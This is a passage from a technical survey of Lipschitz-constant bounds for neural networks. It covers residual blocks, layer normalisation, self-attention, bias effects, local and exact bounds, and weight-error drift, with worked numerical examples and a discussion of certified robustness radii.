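With $W = 1$ and no bias, the block is $x - 2\max(0, x) = -|x|$. Ten such blocks in a row have a norm bound of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ but a true Lipschitz constant of 1. Diagonal scaling cannot help, because a method based on gains alone must allow the activation to have a slope of −1, which turns the block into $3x$. With GELU in place of ReLU, the proof fails and the block's constant can reach $1 + 2 \times 0.129 = 1.258$.

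LipSDP proves the same result if the matrix accounts for the skip connection. For a block with output $Ax + Bw^2$ and two inner layers with weights $C_1$ and $C_2$, the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix} A^\top A - \rho I & C_1^\top T_1 & A^\top B \\ T_1 C_1 & -2T_1 & C_2^\top T_2 \\ B^\top A & T_2 C_2 & B^\top B - 2T_2 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

An ordinary skip connection has $A = I$. In a feedforward network, the top-right and bottom-left corners of the matrix are zero. With a skip connection, the output contains both $Ad$ and $Bw^2$, and squaring their sum puts a cross term in those corners. The convex potential layer has only one inner layer, so the corner falls on the same block as the slope constraint, and the two terms cancel exactly with a multiplier of $2/g^2$.

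The corners complicate the layer-by-layer elimination in ECLipsE. Eliminating the input links the first inner layer to the last layer, and eliminating that first layer links the second layer to the last one. Each step must therefore include the last layer's rows as well as the current layer's. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues derive formulas for this elimination and use them to build residual networks with a chosen bound. An earlier paper, *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (Juston, Norris and colleagues, 2025), avoided the elimination by making each diagonal entry outweigh the rest of its row. This condition is easy to enforce, but it is so strict that it almost removed the nonlinear part of the network.

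An SDP for a stack of residual blocks is even denser, because every block receives the outputs of all earlier blocks. Bounding each block separately and multiplying the bounds avoids this density but, like any split, can loosen the result. If every block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product is also at most 1.

### Normalisation

*Batch normalisation* subtracts a mean from each neuron's value and divides by a standard deviation. During training, both statistics come from the current batch of examples, but a deployed network normally uses fixed, stored values. The layer is then linear and multiplies the value of neuron $i$ by $\gamma_i/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \varepsilon}$, where $\gamma_i$ is a learned scale, $\sigma_i^2$ is the stored variance and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

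It is best to merge these factors into the neighbouring weight matrix before computing norms. For example, if the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ is followed by factors of 1/3 and 1, the merged matrix is the identity, which has norm 1. Multiplying the two separate norms gives a bound of 3.

*Layer normalisation* computes the mean and variance from the entries of the current input, so it is not linear:

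$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \varepsilon}.$$

Shifting every entry by the same amount doesn't change the output. The layer scales a change that stretches the entries away from their mean by $\varepsilon/s^3$, and a change orthogonal to both of these by $1/s$. Both factors reach their maximum, $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, when the entries are all equal. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore about 316 for the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$.

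Moving a two-entry input to layer normalisation from (0, 0) to (0.001, −0.001) moves the output from (0, 0) to (0.302, −0.302), which is 302 times as far. At an input with variance 1, the gain is only about 1. A bound that multiplies the layers' worst-case gains must still use 316 for each layer normalisation, so 24 of them in sequence contribute a factor of $10^{60}$.

If the variance provably stays above $v$, the constant falls to $1/\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$, which is less than 2 for $v = 0.25$. Otherwise the designer can drop the division and keep only the subtraction of the mean, which is linear with norm 1. Brau and colleagues report that *LipsFormer*, a transformer designed to be Lipschitz, replaces layer normalisation with centring of this kind.

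Layer normalisation satisfies a quadratic constraint that an SDP can use. It is the gradient of a convex function, so a change $z$ in its input and the resulting change $w$ in its output satisfy $w \cdot (z - \sqrt\varepsilon\, w) \ge 0$. This is the ReLU constraint with a top slope of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, but it holds only for the whole vector and so allows only one multiplier.

### Why dot-product attention has no global bound

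A *transformer*, the architecture behind current language models, processes a sequence of vectors called *tokens*. Its *self-attention* layers let each token collect information from the others. Token $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each a linear function of the token $x_i$. The layer computes

$$y_i = \sum_j P_{ij} v_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

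where $d$ is the length of a query. The weights $P_{ij}$ come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1 for each $i$.

Self-attention does not fit the assumptions because its scores $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiply tokens by each other, and the attention weights then multiply tokens again. The softmax is not the obstacle. Luo and colleagues correct a published Lipschitz constant for it from 1 to 1/2, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that 1/2 holds in every $\ell_p$ norm.

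Three tokens that are single numbers are enough to show this. Let them be $0$, $s$ and $-s$, and let queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. The first token's scores are all zero, so each weight is 1/3 and the first output is 0. Now move the first token by a small amount $t$. Its scores with the other tokens become $ts$ and $-ts$, so their weights change by about $ts/3$ and $-ts/3$. The output changes by

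$$\frac{t}{3} + \frac{ts}{3}\cdot s + \Big(-\frac{ts}{3}\Big)(-s) = \frac{2s^2 + 1}{3}\, t.$$

The sensitivity is 67 at $s = 10$ and 6,667 at $s = 100$. It grows without limit as $s$ increases, so no global Lipschitz constant exists. Small but finite changes are also amplified. At $s = 10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.76.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) traces the failure to the same situation. A token at zero gives equal weight to all the others, however far apart they are, so a small move can shift its output across the whole distance between them. This sensitivity falls sharply once the token moves away from zero. With tokens 1, 10 and −10, for example, the first token gives almost all its weight to the second, and its output's sensitivity to its own value is only about 0.009.

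### Bounds when the tokens are limited

Attention does have a finite constant if the tokens cannot be arbitrarily long. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) bounds it when each of $n$ tokens has length at most $R$. Luo and colleagues give the formula:

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n},$$

where $A$ is the matrix that produces the scores and $W_V$ the one that produces the values. The bound grows like $\sqrt n$ with the length of the sequence and like $R^2$ with the size of the tokens. The example above shows that growth like $R^2$ can really happen. However, *How Smooth Is Attention?* also proves that for large $R$ it occurs only near an exceptional set of inputs, and that elsewhere the constant is at most a multiple of $\sqrt n$ that does not depend on $R$.

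A sharper bound for a particular input follows from differentiating the layer. Stack the tokens in a matrix $X$. A change in the tokens alters the output directly, through the values, and indirectly, through the weights. The direct effect is at most $\|P\|\,\|W_V\|$ times the change. For the indirect effect, the scores contain $X$ twice, so they change by at most $2\|X\|\,\|A\|$ times the change. The softmax then multiplies this by the norm of its own Jacobian, $J_i$ for token $i$, and the values multiply it by $\|X\|\,\|W_V\|$. Together,

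$$\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|J_i\|\Big).$$

For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, this bound gives 134, twice the true local value of 67. The formula from *How Smooth Is Attention?* gives 624, though it covers every input with tokens up to length 10. An older local bound that Luo and colleagues list gives 4,800.

A certificate needs more than a bound at one point, because the gradient may be steeper nearby. To cover every change up to length $\delta$, we replace $\|J_i\|$ with its maximum of 1/2, $\|P\|$ with its maximum of $\sqrt n$, and $\|X\|$ with $\|X\| + \delta$. For the same tokens and $\delta = 1$, the bound is 231.

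*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the attention weights using limits on the scores. If each score lies in a known interval, a token's weight is largest when its own score is at the top of its interval and all the others are at the bottom, and smallest in the opposite case. With three tokens and scores between −0.1 and 0.1, each weight must lie between 0.290 and 0.380. The paper also proves that the absolute changes in one token's weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes. Raising all the scores by the same amount therefore leaves the weights unchanged, which a bound based only on the norm of the score change would miss.

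Layer normalisation limits the length of a token with $m$ entries to at most $\sqrt m$, whatever the input. Attention preceded by layer normalisation is therefore globally Lipschitz if $\varepsilon$ is not zero. But the Lipschitz constant that follows from the formulas is far too large to use. For 1,000 tokens with 768 entries each and $\|A\| = \|W_V\| = 1$, the bound for the two layers together is about 27 million.

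### Changing the attention formula

*L2 attention*, from *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, replaces each dot product with a negative squared distance, $-\|q_i - k_j\|^2$. Distant tokens then receive exponentially small weights. For the tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$, the first output's sensitivity to its own token becomes

$$\frac{1 + 4s^2 e^{-s^2}}{1 + 2e^{-s^2}},$$

which never exceeds 1.65 and is almost exactly 1 at $s = 10$.

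The queries and keys must use the same weights for this to work. If the query weights are zero and the key weights are 1, then for two tokens, $s$ and $-s$, both scores are $-s^2$ and both attention weights are 1/2, but the sensitivity of the output to the first token is $\tfrac12 - s^2$, which is unbounded as $s$ grows. The formula for L2 attention in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) has separate query and key weights, so an implementation has to add the restriction that they are equal. If the values depend on a part of the token that the queries ignore, two tokens can also have similar queries and keys but very different values. The original multihead version prevents this by passing the values through the query weights as well. Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound still gets worse as the sequence gets longer.

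LipsFormer uses *scaled cosine similarity*, which divides queries and keys by their lengths so that every score lies between fixed limits. Like layer normalisation, this division needs a positive $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, and its gain near zero is large if $\varepsilon$ is small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports that LipsFormer's official code may set $\varepsilon$ to zero, in which case no bound exists.

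### Transformers trained with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers whose Lipschitz bound stays below a chosen limit throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and made three other changes:

- They divided the attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. Attention then has Lipschitz constant 1 in their norm, up to a fixed factor that they divide out, as long as the queries, keys and values have size at most 1.
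- They replaced each skip connection with a weighted average, $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac1N\phi(x)$, for a network with $N$ layers. If $\phi$ has constant 1, so does the average, whereas $x + \phi(x)$ can double the bound at every layer.
- They capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, and the size of the tokens entering the network.

The calculation first bounds the size of the activations, layer by layer. It then uses those limits to bound each attention layer, and combines the layers' bounds by multiplication and addition. If the weight norms stay at 1, the activation norms do too, and the overall bound does not grow with depth. With larger weights, the activation limits grow from layer to layer, and so do the attention bounds.

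The largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text.

| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| ordinary transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The capped transformer needed four times as much training data to match the ordinary transformer, and its bound was then $10^{264}$. With a margin of 5, that bound certifies a radius of about $10^{-264}$, which is too small to be useful. The bound is probably very loose, since the model's largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The caps did make training more stable, since the same architecture diverged without them.

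The results were better on a much smaller task, in which a transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may be poorly tuned. The model had only three layers, so the bound had few layers over which to grow.

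These bounds are not directly comparable with the Euclidean ones in the earlier sections, because Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by the root mean square of its entries in the token that changes most. Converting a bound to Euclidean length for one output position multiplies it by the square root of the ratio of output scores to entries in an input token. With 50,000 possible next tokens and 768 entries, the factor is about 8, so a bound of 10 becomes about 81, and a margin of 5 gives a certified radius of 0.044. That radius applies to the vectors that represent the words, so the certificate covers replacing one word with another only if the distance between their vectors is within the radius.

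The looseness comes partly from combining the layers, again, by multiplying norms. Newhouse and colleagues leave tighter methods such as LipSDP to future work. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

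## What the bounds miss about biases and the input region

The earlier calculations used only the weights of the two-neuron network $f(x) = \max(0, 2x) - \max(0, x)$ to bound its Lipschitz constant. Biases cancelled out of those calculations, but they determine which neurons are active together and so can change the true Lipschitz constant.

Without biases, both neurons switch on at $x = 0$, so the slope of $f$ is 0 or 1. Adding a bias of 2 to the first neuron gives

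$$g(x) = \max(0, 2x + 2) - \max(0, x).$$

The first neuron now switches on at $x = -1$ and is active alone until $x = 0$. The output rises from 0 to 2 there, so the true constant is 2 instead of 1. None of the earlier bounds changes. The tightest, LipSDP-Neuron's 2, is twice the true constant of $f$ and equal to that of $g$. A method that uses only the weights cannot distinguish the two networks, so its bound must hold for both.

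### Dead neurons

A *dead neuron* has the same, or almost the same, output for every input to the network. The second neuron in the earlier example $y = \max(0, 1000x)$, $z = \max(0, -1000y)$ is dead, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, although the layer-norm product is $10^6$. Scaling cannot lower the product because each layer has a single neuron. LipSDP also gives $10^6$ because it allows both slopes to be 1.

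Adding a bias of 1 to the second neuron activates it. Then $z = \max(0, 1 - 1000y)$, and raising $x$ from 0 to one millionth lowers $z$ from 1 to 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is $10^6$.

Here it is easy to see that the neuron is dead. Kuang and colleagues give a harder case, which in simplified form is

$$z = 10^6 \max\big(0,\; 1 - \max(0, u)\big),$$

where $u$ is the output of an earlier part of the network. The neuron is extremely steep while $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and flat everywhere else. Its effect on the Lipschitz constant depends on whether any input can bring $u$ into that window, and answering such questions is NP-hard in general. No fast method can therefore find every dead neuron.

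### Looseness that grows with width

Kuang and colleagues also prove that, for both ReLU and tanh, the product of the layer norms can grow in proportion to a network's width while changing only the biases moves the true constant between zero and a fixed fraction of that width.

Their ReLU construction is the earlier network of 100 neurons with alternating output weights, which cancel when every bias is 1. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the 50 neurons with a bias of 1 are active for $x$ between −1 and 1. They all have the same output weight, so the slope there has size 50. The product bound stays at 100, and the LipSDP-Layer bound stays at 50.

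For tanh they use pairs of neurons, and 50 pairs give the function

$$50\big(\tanh x - \tanh(x + t)\big).$$

The product is again 100 for every $t$. At $t = 0$ the function is zero, and at $t = 1$ its slope at the origin has magnitude 29. With 100 sine neurons and equal weights, the true constant is 100 if all the biases are zero and 0 if they alternate between 0 and $\pi$.

These networks were built to make the bounds fail. For trained networks, the best evidence comes from exact calculations, which are possible only at small sizes. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons to predict wine quality from 11 measurements. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1.74, while LipSDP-Neuron gives 1.84 and the layer-norm product is 5.86. Everything LipSDP ignores, including the biases, therefore accounts for an overestimate of only 6%. A network with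 MaxMin activations, trained to predict the age of abalone, had a true constant of 4.49 and an SDP bound of 8.83. The overestimate can thus vary a lot between networks, though two small examples cannot establish what happens in large ones.

### Narrowing the slope ranges

The remedy is to consider only a small region of inputs. Over that region, each neuron's own input stays within an interval, where the activation may have a much narrower range of slopes than it has overall. One then solves the same structured problem with the narrower ranges.

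When the inputs to the two-neuron network $f$ lie between 2 and 4, the first neuron receives values from 4 to 8 and the second from 2 to 4, so both slopes are known to be exactly 1. The network is then $2x - x = x$, with a constant of 1. The layer-norm product uses only the largest slope, which was already 1, so it improves only if one first merges the two layers into a single weight.

On an interval that contains a switching point, some uncertainty remains. For $g$ between −0.5 and 1, the first neuron receives values from 1 to 4 and has slope 1, while the second can be on or off. If $d$ is the input change and $w$ the change in the second neuron's output, the output change is $2d - w$, and

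$$4d^2 - (2d - w)^2 = 4w(d - w) + 3w^2 \ge 0.$$

The first term on the right is the slope constraint with its multiplier. The bound is 2, which is exact because the slope of $g$ is 2 between −0.5 and 0.

With smooth activations, the bound tightens more gradually than with ReLU as the input region shrinks. If tanh replaces ReLU in $f$, LipSDP-Neuron still gives 2 over all inputs. For $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the slopes lie in $[0.420, 1]$ for the first neuron and $[0.786, 1]$ for the second, so the bound falls to $2 - 0.786 = 1.214$. Between −0.1 and 0.1 it is 1.010, and the true constant is 1.

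The input region can sometimes be large. Because $y$ is never negative, the dead neuron with input $-1000y$ has slope 0 for every real $x$, and tracking the ranges gives the correct constant of 0. Many networks also receive inputs from a known range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses the biases and the range imposed by input normalisation to narrow the range of possible slopes in every layer. The resulting bound covers every permitted input, so it has to be computed only once.

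### The region must contain the certified ball

A local bound says nothing about inputs outside its region. If $L_R$ is valid for all inputs within distance $R$ of $x$, the certified radius is

$$r = \min\Big(R,\; \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L_R}\Big),$$

where $m$ is the margin. The same limit applies to any other bound that assumes restricted inputs, such as those for attention.

The network $g$ shows why the minimum is needed. Its output at input 3 is 5, and the factor of $\sqrt2$ does not apply because the sign of the output decides the class.

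| Distance $R$ from input 3 | Slopes of the two neurons | $L_R$ | $5/L_R$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and [0, 1] | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| unlimited | [0, 1] and [0, 1] | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The output reaches zero at $x = -1$, a distance of 4. Using the local constant of 1 without the limit would give a radius of 5, which is too large. The largest valid certificate in the table comes from $R = 3$. A smaller region limits the certificate to a smaller radius, and a larger one includes the steep stretch below zero, which raises the constant. In practice one tries several values of $R$ and keeps the largest $r$.

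Ebihara and colleagues avoid the division by bounding how far the output can move from its value at the chosen input, rather than a ratio over all pairs of inputs. The prediction is safe throughout the ball if this distance is smaller than $m/\sqrt2$, or smaller than $m$ for a single output. For $g$ at input 3, the largest movement is $R$ for radii up to 3 and $3 + 2(R - 3)$ for radii from 3 to 4. Because the steeper slope applies only to the part of the radius beyond 3, the movement stays below 5 for every $R$ under 4, so computing it exactly would certify the full radius.

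### Carrying the ranges through a deep network

The simplest way to find the intervals is to pass lower and upper limits from layer to layer. This ignores that different neurons depend on the same input. For $f$ with $x$ between 0 and 6, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 12 and the second's between 0 and 6. Subtracting the intervals gives −6 to 12, but the output is between 0 and 6. *Symbolic propagation* keeps a formula in $x$ as long as a neuron's slope is known, so it computes $2x - x = x$ and gets the right interval.

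Boxes also approximate Euclidean balls poorly. Suppose a neuron reads 784 pixels with a weight of 0.05 each. A perturbation of length $r$ can change the neuron's weighted sum by at most $1.4r$, the length of the weight vector times $r$. A box that contains all these perturbations must let each pixel change by $r$ independently, which raises the limit to $39.2r$, 28 times as large.

Xu and Sivaranjani get Euclidean intervals almost for free from the layer-by-layer recursion. The diagonal entries of the matrix $\Gamma_k$ are squared bounds on how strongly the network's input can affect each neuron in layer $k$. If neuron $i$ receives $p_i$ at the centre of the ball, then within distance $R$ it receives a value in

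$$p_i \pm R\sqrt{(\Gamma_k)_{ii}}.$$

The algorithm computes these intervals, narrows the slope ranges, chooses the multipliers for the layer and moves on to the next. The biases enter only through the values $p_i$.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never worsen the best bound from the joint SDP. The proof does not cover multipliers chosen one layer at a time, so it is sensible to compute the global bound too and keep the smaller one. A neuron whose range shrinks to a single slope needs separate treatment, because its multiplier can then grow without limit and cause problems in the solver. If all the slopes in a layer are fixed, one can merge it with the next layer. Ebihara and colleagues likewise remove neurons that cannot switch within the ball, because their SDP would otherwise be too large for networks with hundreds of ReLUs.

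Two of Xu and Sivaranjani's formulas for the slope ranges are unsafe. Their upper limit for tanh is correct only if the interval does not contain zero. For the interval from −1 to 1 it gives 0.42, but tanh has slope 1 at the origin. For ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU equal to $\gamma(e^x - 1)$ for negative $x$, they give a lower limit of $\gamma$, but the slope falls to $\gamma e^a$ at the left end $a$ of the interval. Their general definition, which takes the smallest and largest slope on the interval, is correct, and an implementation should use it.

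Restricting the bound to a small input region can make it enormously tighter. One test network had 30 layers of 128 neurons with leaky ReLU, and its layer-norm product was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$. The norm of the gradient at the chosen input was 0.0015. The most accurate version of the algorithm gave a bound close to that value once the radius was about 1/25 or less, and a faster version needed a radius of about 1/125. No valid local bound can be lower than the gradient norm, so these bounds were nearly as tight as possible.

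Results on trained classifiers are more modest. Xu and Sivaranjani used an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, trained to keep its gradients small, and certified a sample of 20 inputs. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times the radius given by the product of the layer norms, which was 236. Part of that factor comes from using any structured method instead of the norm product, but they did not report the radii from a global SDP that would show how much. The factor also depends on the software using correct slope ranges for ELU.

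A local bound has to be recomputed for each input, whereas a single global bound applies to every input. At ten seconds per image, certifying the 10,000 MNIST test images with local bounds would take about 28 hours.

### Splitting the region until the bound is exact

*Branch-and-bound* removes the remaining looseness by dividing the region into pieces on which the network is linear. Splittgerber's version, which extends an earlier algorithm for ReLU to any piecewise linear activation, works as follows:

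1. Use symbolic propagation to find the neurons whose slopes are not yet fixed on the region.
2. If there are none, compute the norm of the network's single Jacobian. This is the exact constant for the piece.
3. Otherwise, compute an upper limit for every entry of the Jacobian and take the norm of the resulting matrix as an upper bound.
4. Split the piece with the largest upper bound at the switching point of an undecided neuron, and discard any part that is empty or whose bound is below a value already reached elsewhere.

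For $f$ over all inputs, the starting bound is 2. Splitting at $x = 0$ fixes both neurons on each side, with slopes of 0 and 1, so the constant is 1. For $g$, splitting at −1 and then at 0 finds the interval with slope 2. The method accounts for the biases because it considers only combinations of slopes that occur at some input. Stopping it at any time still gives valid upper and lower bounds.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially, but a smaller region contains fewer. Splittgerber timed the method over a box around the origin, using a wine network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons and MaxMin activations.

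| Largest size of each input entry | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

The SDP for sorting activations gave a global bound of 4.70 in 0.012 seconds, so the exact calculation tightened the bound by 10% but took about 30,000 times as long. With ReLU in the same architecture, the exact calculation had not finished after 12 hours. For a ReLU network with 44 hidden neurons, trained on bicycle-hire data, it took almost 11 hours, and for the MaxMin counterpart it had not finished after 24 hours.

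These runs also show the error in LipSDP-Network, the variant with false pairwise constraints. It gave a bound of 1.30 for the small wine network, whose true constant is 1.74, and 5,895 for the bicycle network, whose true constant is 10,802. The error therefore makes bounds invalid for ordinary trained networks as well as for the counterexamples designed to reveal it.

The exact problem remains hard in the worst case even when the region is limited. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, even for ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 22/21, or about 5%, unless P = NP. The proof uses a tent-shaped function that rises and falls once over the interval. Composing it with itself $n$ times takes a number of layers proportional to $n$ but produces $2^n$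 linear pieces. A small enough ball around a typical input lies within one piece, so the local problem becomes easy as the radius shrinks.

In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler published another method in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. Kuang and colleagues describe it as an exponential-time algorithm built around an SDP.

### Comparing the local methods

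| Method | Guarantee | Reported cost | Suitable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic propagation alone | upper bound | under 0.05 s for fewer than 50 neurons | small |
| Layer-by-layer local SDP | upper bound | under an hour for 60 layers of 120 neurons | small to moderate |
| SDP around one input | limit on output movement, sometimes provably exact | needs model reduction for hundreds of neurons | ball around that input |
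| Branch-and-bound | exact, or upper and lower bounds if stopped | 2 seconds to more than 24 hours for fewer than 50 neurons | any, but time grows with size |

Bounds from symbolic propagation loosen quickly as the region grows. Over all inputs, Splittgerber obtained a bound of 4.78 for the small wine network, which is tighter than the layer-norm product of 5.86 but much looser than LipSDP-Neuron's 1.84. For the bicycle network with MaxMin, propagation gave 58,484, more than four times the layer-norm product. Propagation is more useful for finding slope ranges for an SDP than as a standalone bound.

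Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a global method for a large region, because the local bound approaches the global one and takes more computation. A certificate for a single image needs only a small region, so local methods suit it well. The exact method is practical for small networks on tabular data and for checking whether a faster method's bounds are valid.

### Perturbations limited per coordinate

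The certificates so far limit the Euclidean length of a perturbation. Many robustness tests instead allow every input entry to change by up to $\varepsilon$. With $n$ entries, such a perturbation can have length $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, so a Euclidean radius $r$ guarantees safety only for

$$\varepsilon < \frac{r}{\sqrt n}.$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the divisor is 28. The best radius in the first section's comparison, 0.198 at a margin of 5, therefore covers changes of up to 0.007 per pixel, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

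How much the Euclidean bound overestimates the effect of changing each of the $n$ pixels by up to $\varepsilon$ depends on the network. Splittgerber's definition of the Lipschitz constant allows different norms for the input and the output, so the overestimate can be calculated exactly. For one output with gradient $v$, the largest effect is $\varepsilon\sum_i |v_i|$, while the Euclidean bound is $\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\|v\|$. The two are equal if the gradient has the same magnitude at every pixel. If it is spread evenly over only 49 of the 784 pixels, the Euclidean bound is 4 times too large, and if the output depends on a single pixel, it is 28 times too large.

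An SDP can recover much of this loss with one change. In the LipSDP condition, replace $\rho\,\|d\|^2$ with $\sum_i \rho_i d_i^2$, which gives each input entry its own non-negative weight. If the condition holds, then

$$\|e\|^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \rho_i d_i^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2 \sum_i \rho_i,$$

so one minimises the sum of the weights. Equal weights give the Euclidean conversion back, which means that the new bound is never worse. For a network whose output is just its first input entry, the best choice is $\rho_1 = 1$ and zero for the rest, and the bound falls from 28 to the correct value of 1.

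## Allowing for errors in the weights

The bounds so far hold for one exact set of weights, but a deployed network often runs with slightly different ones. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, *pruning* sets some weights to zero, and an engineer may replace a layer with an approximation that takes less computation. The hardware also rounds the result of almost every operation.

Errors in the weights can change how much the network can amplify an input change, which determines its certified radius. Separately, they can move its output away from the original network's at the same input, which can change the prediction. For example, adding 10 to one score moves the output by 10 but leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged, whereas adding $0.001\sin(10^6 x)$ barely moves the output but can raise the Lipschitz constant by 1,000.

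If the altered weights are known, applying the earlier methods to them answers the first question. Weight uncertainty matters when the weights could take any value within a tolerance, for example on analogue hardware.

### How far the output can drift

Let the altered weights be $\hat W^k = W^k + E^k$. Swap them into the network one layer at a time, starting with the last. When layer $k$ changes, the layers before it are still the original ones, so it receives the original signal $x^k$ and its result changes by $E^k x^k$. Everything after that point is already altered and amplifies the change by at most some factor $G_k$, with $G_\ell = 1$. Adding up the swaps gives

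$$\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} G_k\,\|E^k x^k\|.$$

This is the *telescoping bound*, so called because the intermediate networks cancel in the sum. Any Lipschitz bound for the later layers can serve as $G_k$, including one from LipSDP. An altered bias adds its own error to $E^k x^k$. If a layer is replaced, the largest error in that layer's result takes the place of $\|E^k x^k\|$.

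In the two-neuron network $f(x) = \max(0, 2x) - \max(0, x)$ at input 3, suppose the vector of hidden weights and the vector of output weights each have an error of norm 0.1. The error in the hidden weights changes the hidden values by at most 0.3 in norm. The altered output weights have norm at most $\sqrt2 + 0.1 = 1.514$, so this changes the output by at most $0.3 \times 1.514 = 0.454$. The original hidden values are 6 and 3, with norm 6.708, so the error in the output weights adds at most $0.1 \times 6.708 = 0.671$. The bound on the total drift is therefore 1.125, compared with 1.106 for the worst errors of this size.

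### Dividing an error budget among layers

Suppose a network with three weight matrices has a margin of 1.7 at some input. Its prediction cannot change while the drift stays below $1.7/\sqrt2 = 1.202$, so set a budget of 1.2. Let the second and third matrices have norms of at most 3 and 2, errors included, and let the signals entering the three layers have lengths 4, 5 and 8. The budget then requires

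$$24\,\|E^0\| + 10\,\|E^1\| + 8\,\|E^2\| \le 1.2.$$

Giving each layer a third of the budget is simple but can waste storage. One extra bit per weight roughly halves a layer's error, but takes more storage in a layer with more weights. The total number of bits is smallest when each layer's share of the drift is proportional to its number of weights. The table uses the layer sizes of the small MNIST network from the earlier comparisons.

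| Layer | Weights | Allowed error norm, equal shares | Allowed error norm, shares by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,400 | 0.0167 | 0.0438 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.0400 | 0.0134 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.0500 | 0.0017 |

The second division saves about one bit per weight, before rounding to whole bits. The calculation can cover many inputs by using the smallest margin and the longest signal at each layer.

Precision can also vary between neurons. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) describes how a neuron's relative error grows with two *condition numbers*, one for its weighted sum and one for its activation. For a sum, this number is the total size of the terms divided by the size of the result. The two-neuron network computes $6 - 3 = 3$ at input 3, so the condition number is $9/3 = 3$, and relative errors of 0.1% in the hidden values can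 become 0.3% in the output. The paper's algorithm computes a layer in low precision, estimates the condition numbers, and recomputes only the sensitive neurons in higher precision. On MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), this often gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than using one precision throughout. The method does not certify the result, because the condition numbers are only estimates.

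### How much the altered network can amplify a change

For the two-neuron network, errors of norm 0.1 raise the layer-norm product from 3.162 to

$$(\sqrt5 + 0.1)(\sqrt2 + 0.1) \approx 3.54.$$

We can find the true worst case by fixing the activation slopes and choosing the worst errors for those slopes. The gain is linear in each slope, so we only need to check slopes of 0 and 1.

| Slopes of the two neurons | Largest gain |
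|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | $(2 + 0.1)(1 + 0.1) = 2.31$ |
| 0 and 1 | $(1 + 0.1)(1 + 0.1) = 1.21$ |
| 1 and 1 | 1.37 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 |

The worst case is 2.31, compared with 2 for exact weights. It occurs when both errors fall entirely on the first neuron's weights.

Enumeration is impossible for large networks, but the block-diagonal framework extends to weight errors. Give each weight matrix its own full block beside the activation blocks. With input change $d$, the two-neuron network becomes

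$$z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} d + 0.1\,a, \qquad e = w_1 - w_2 + 0.1\,b, \qquad \|a\| \le |d|, \quad |b| \le \|w\|,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of the two weight-error blocks. To find the worst-case gain with μ, divide the output by a trial value, close the loop through the fictitious block, and look for the smallest trial value that keeps μ at or below 1.

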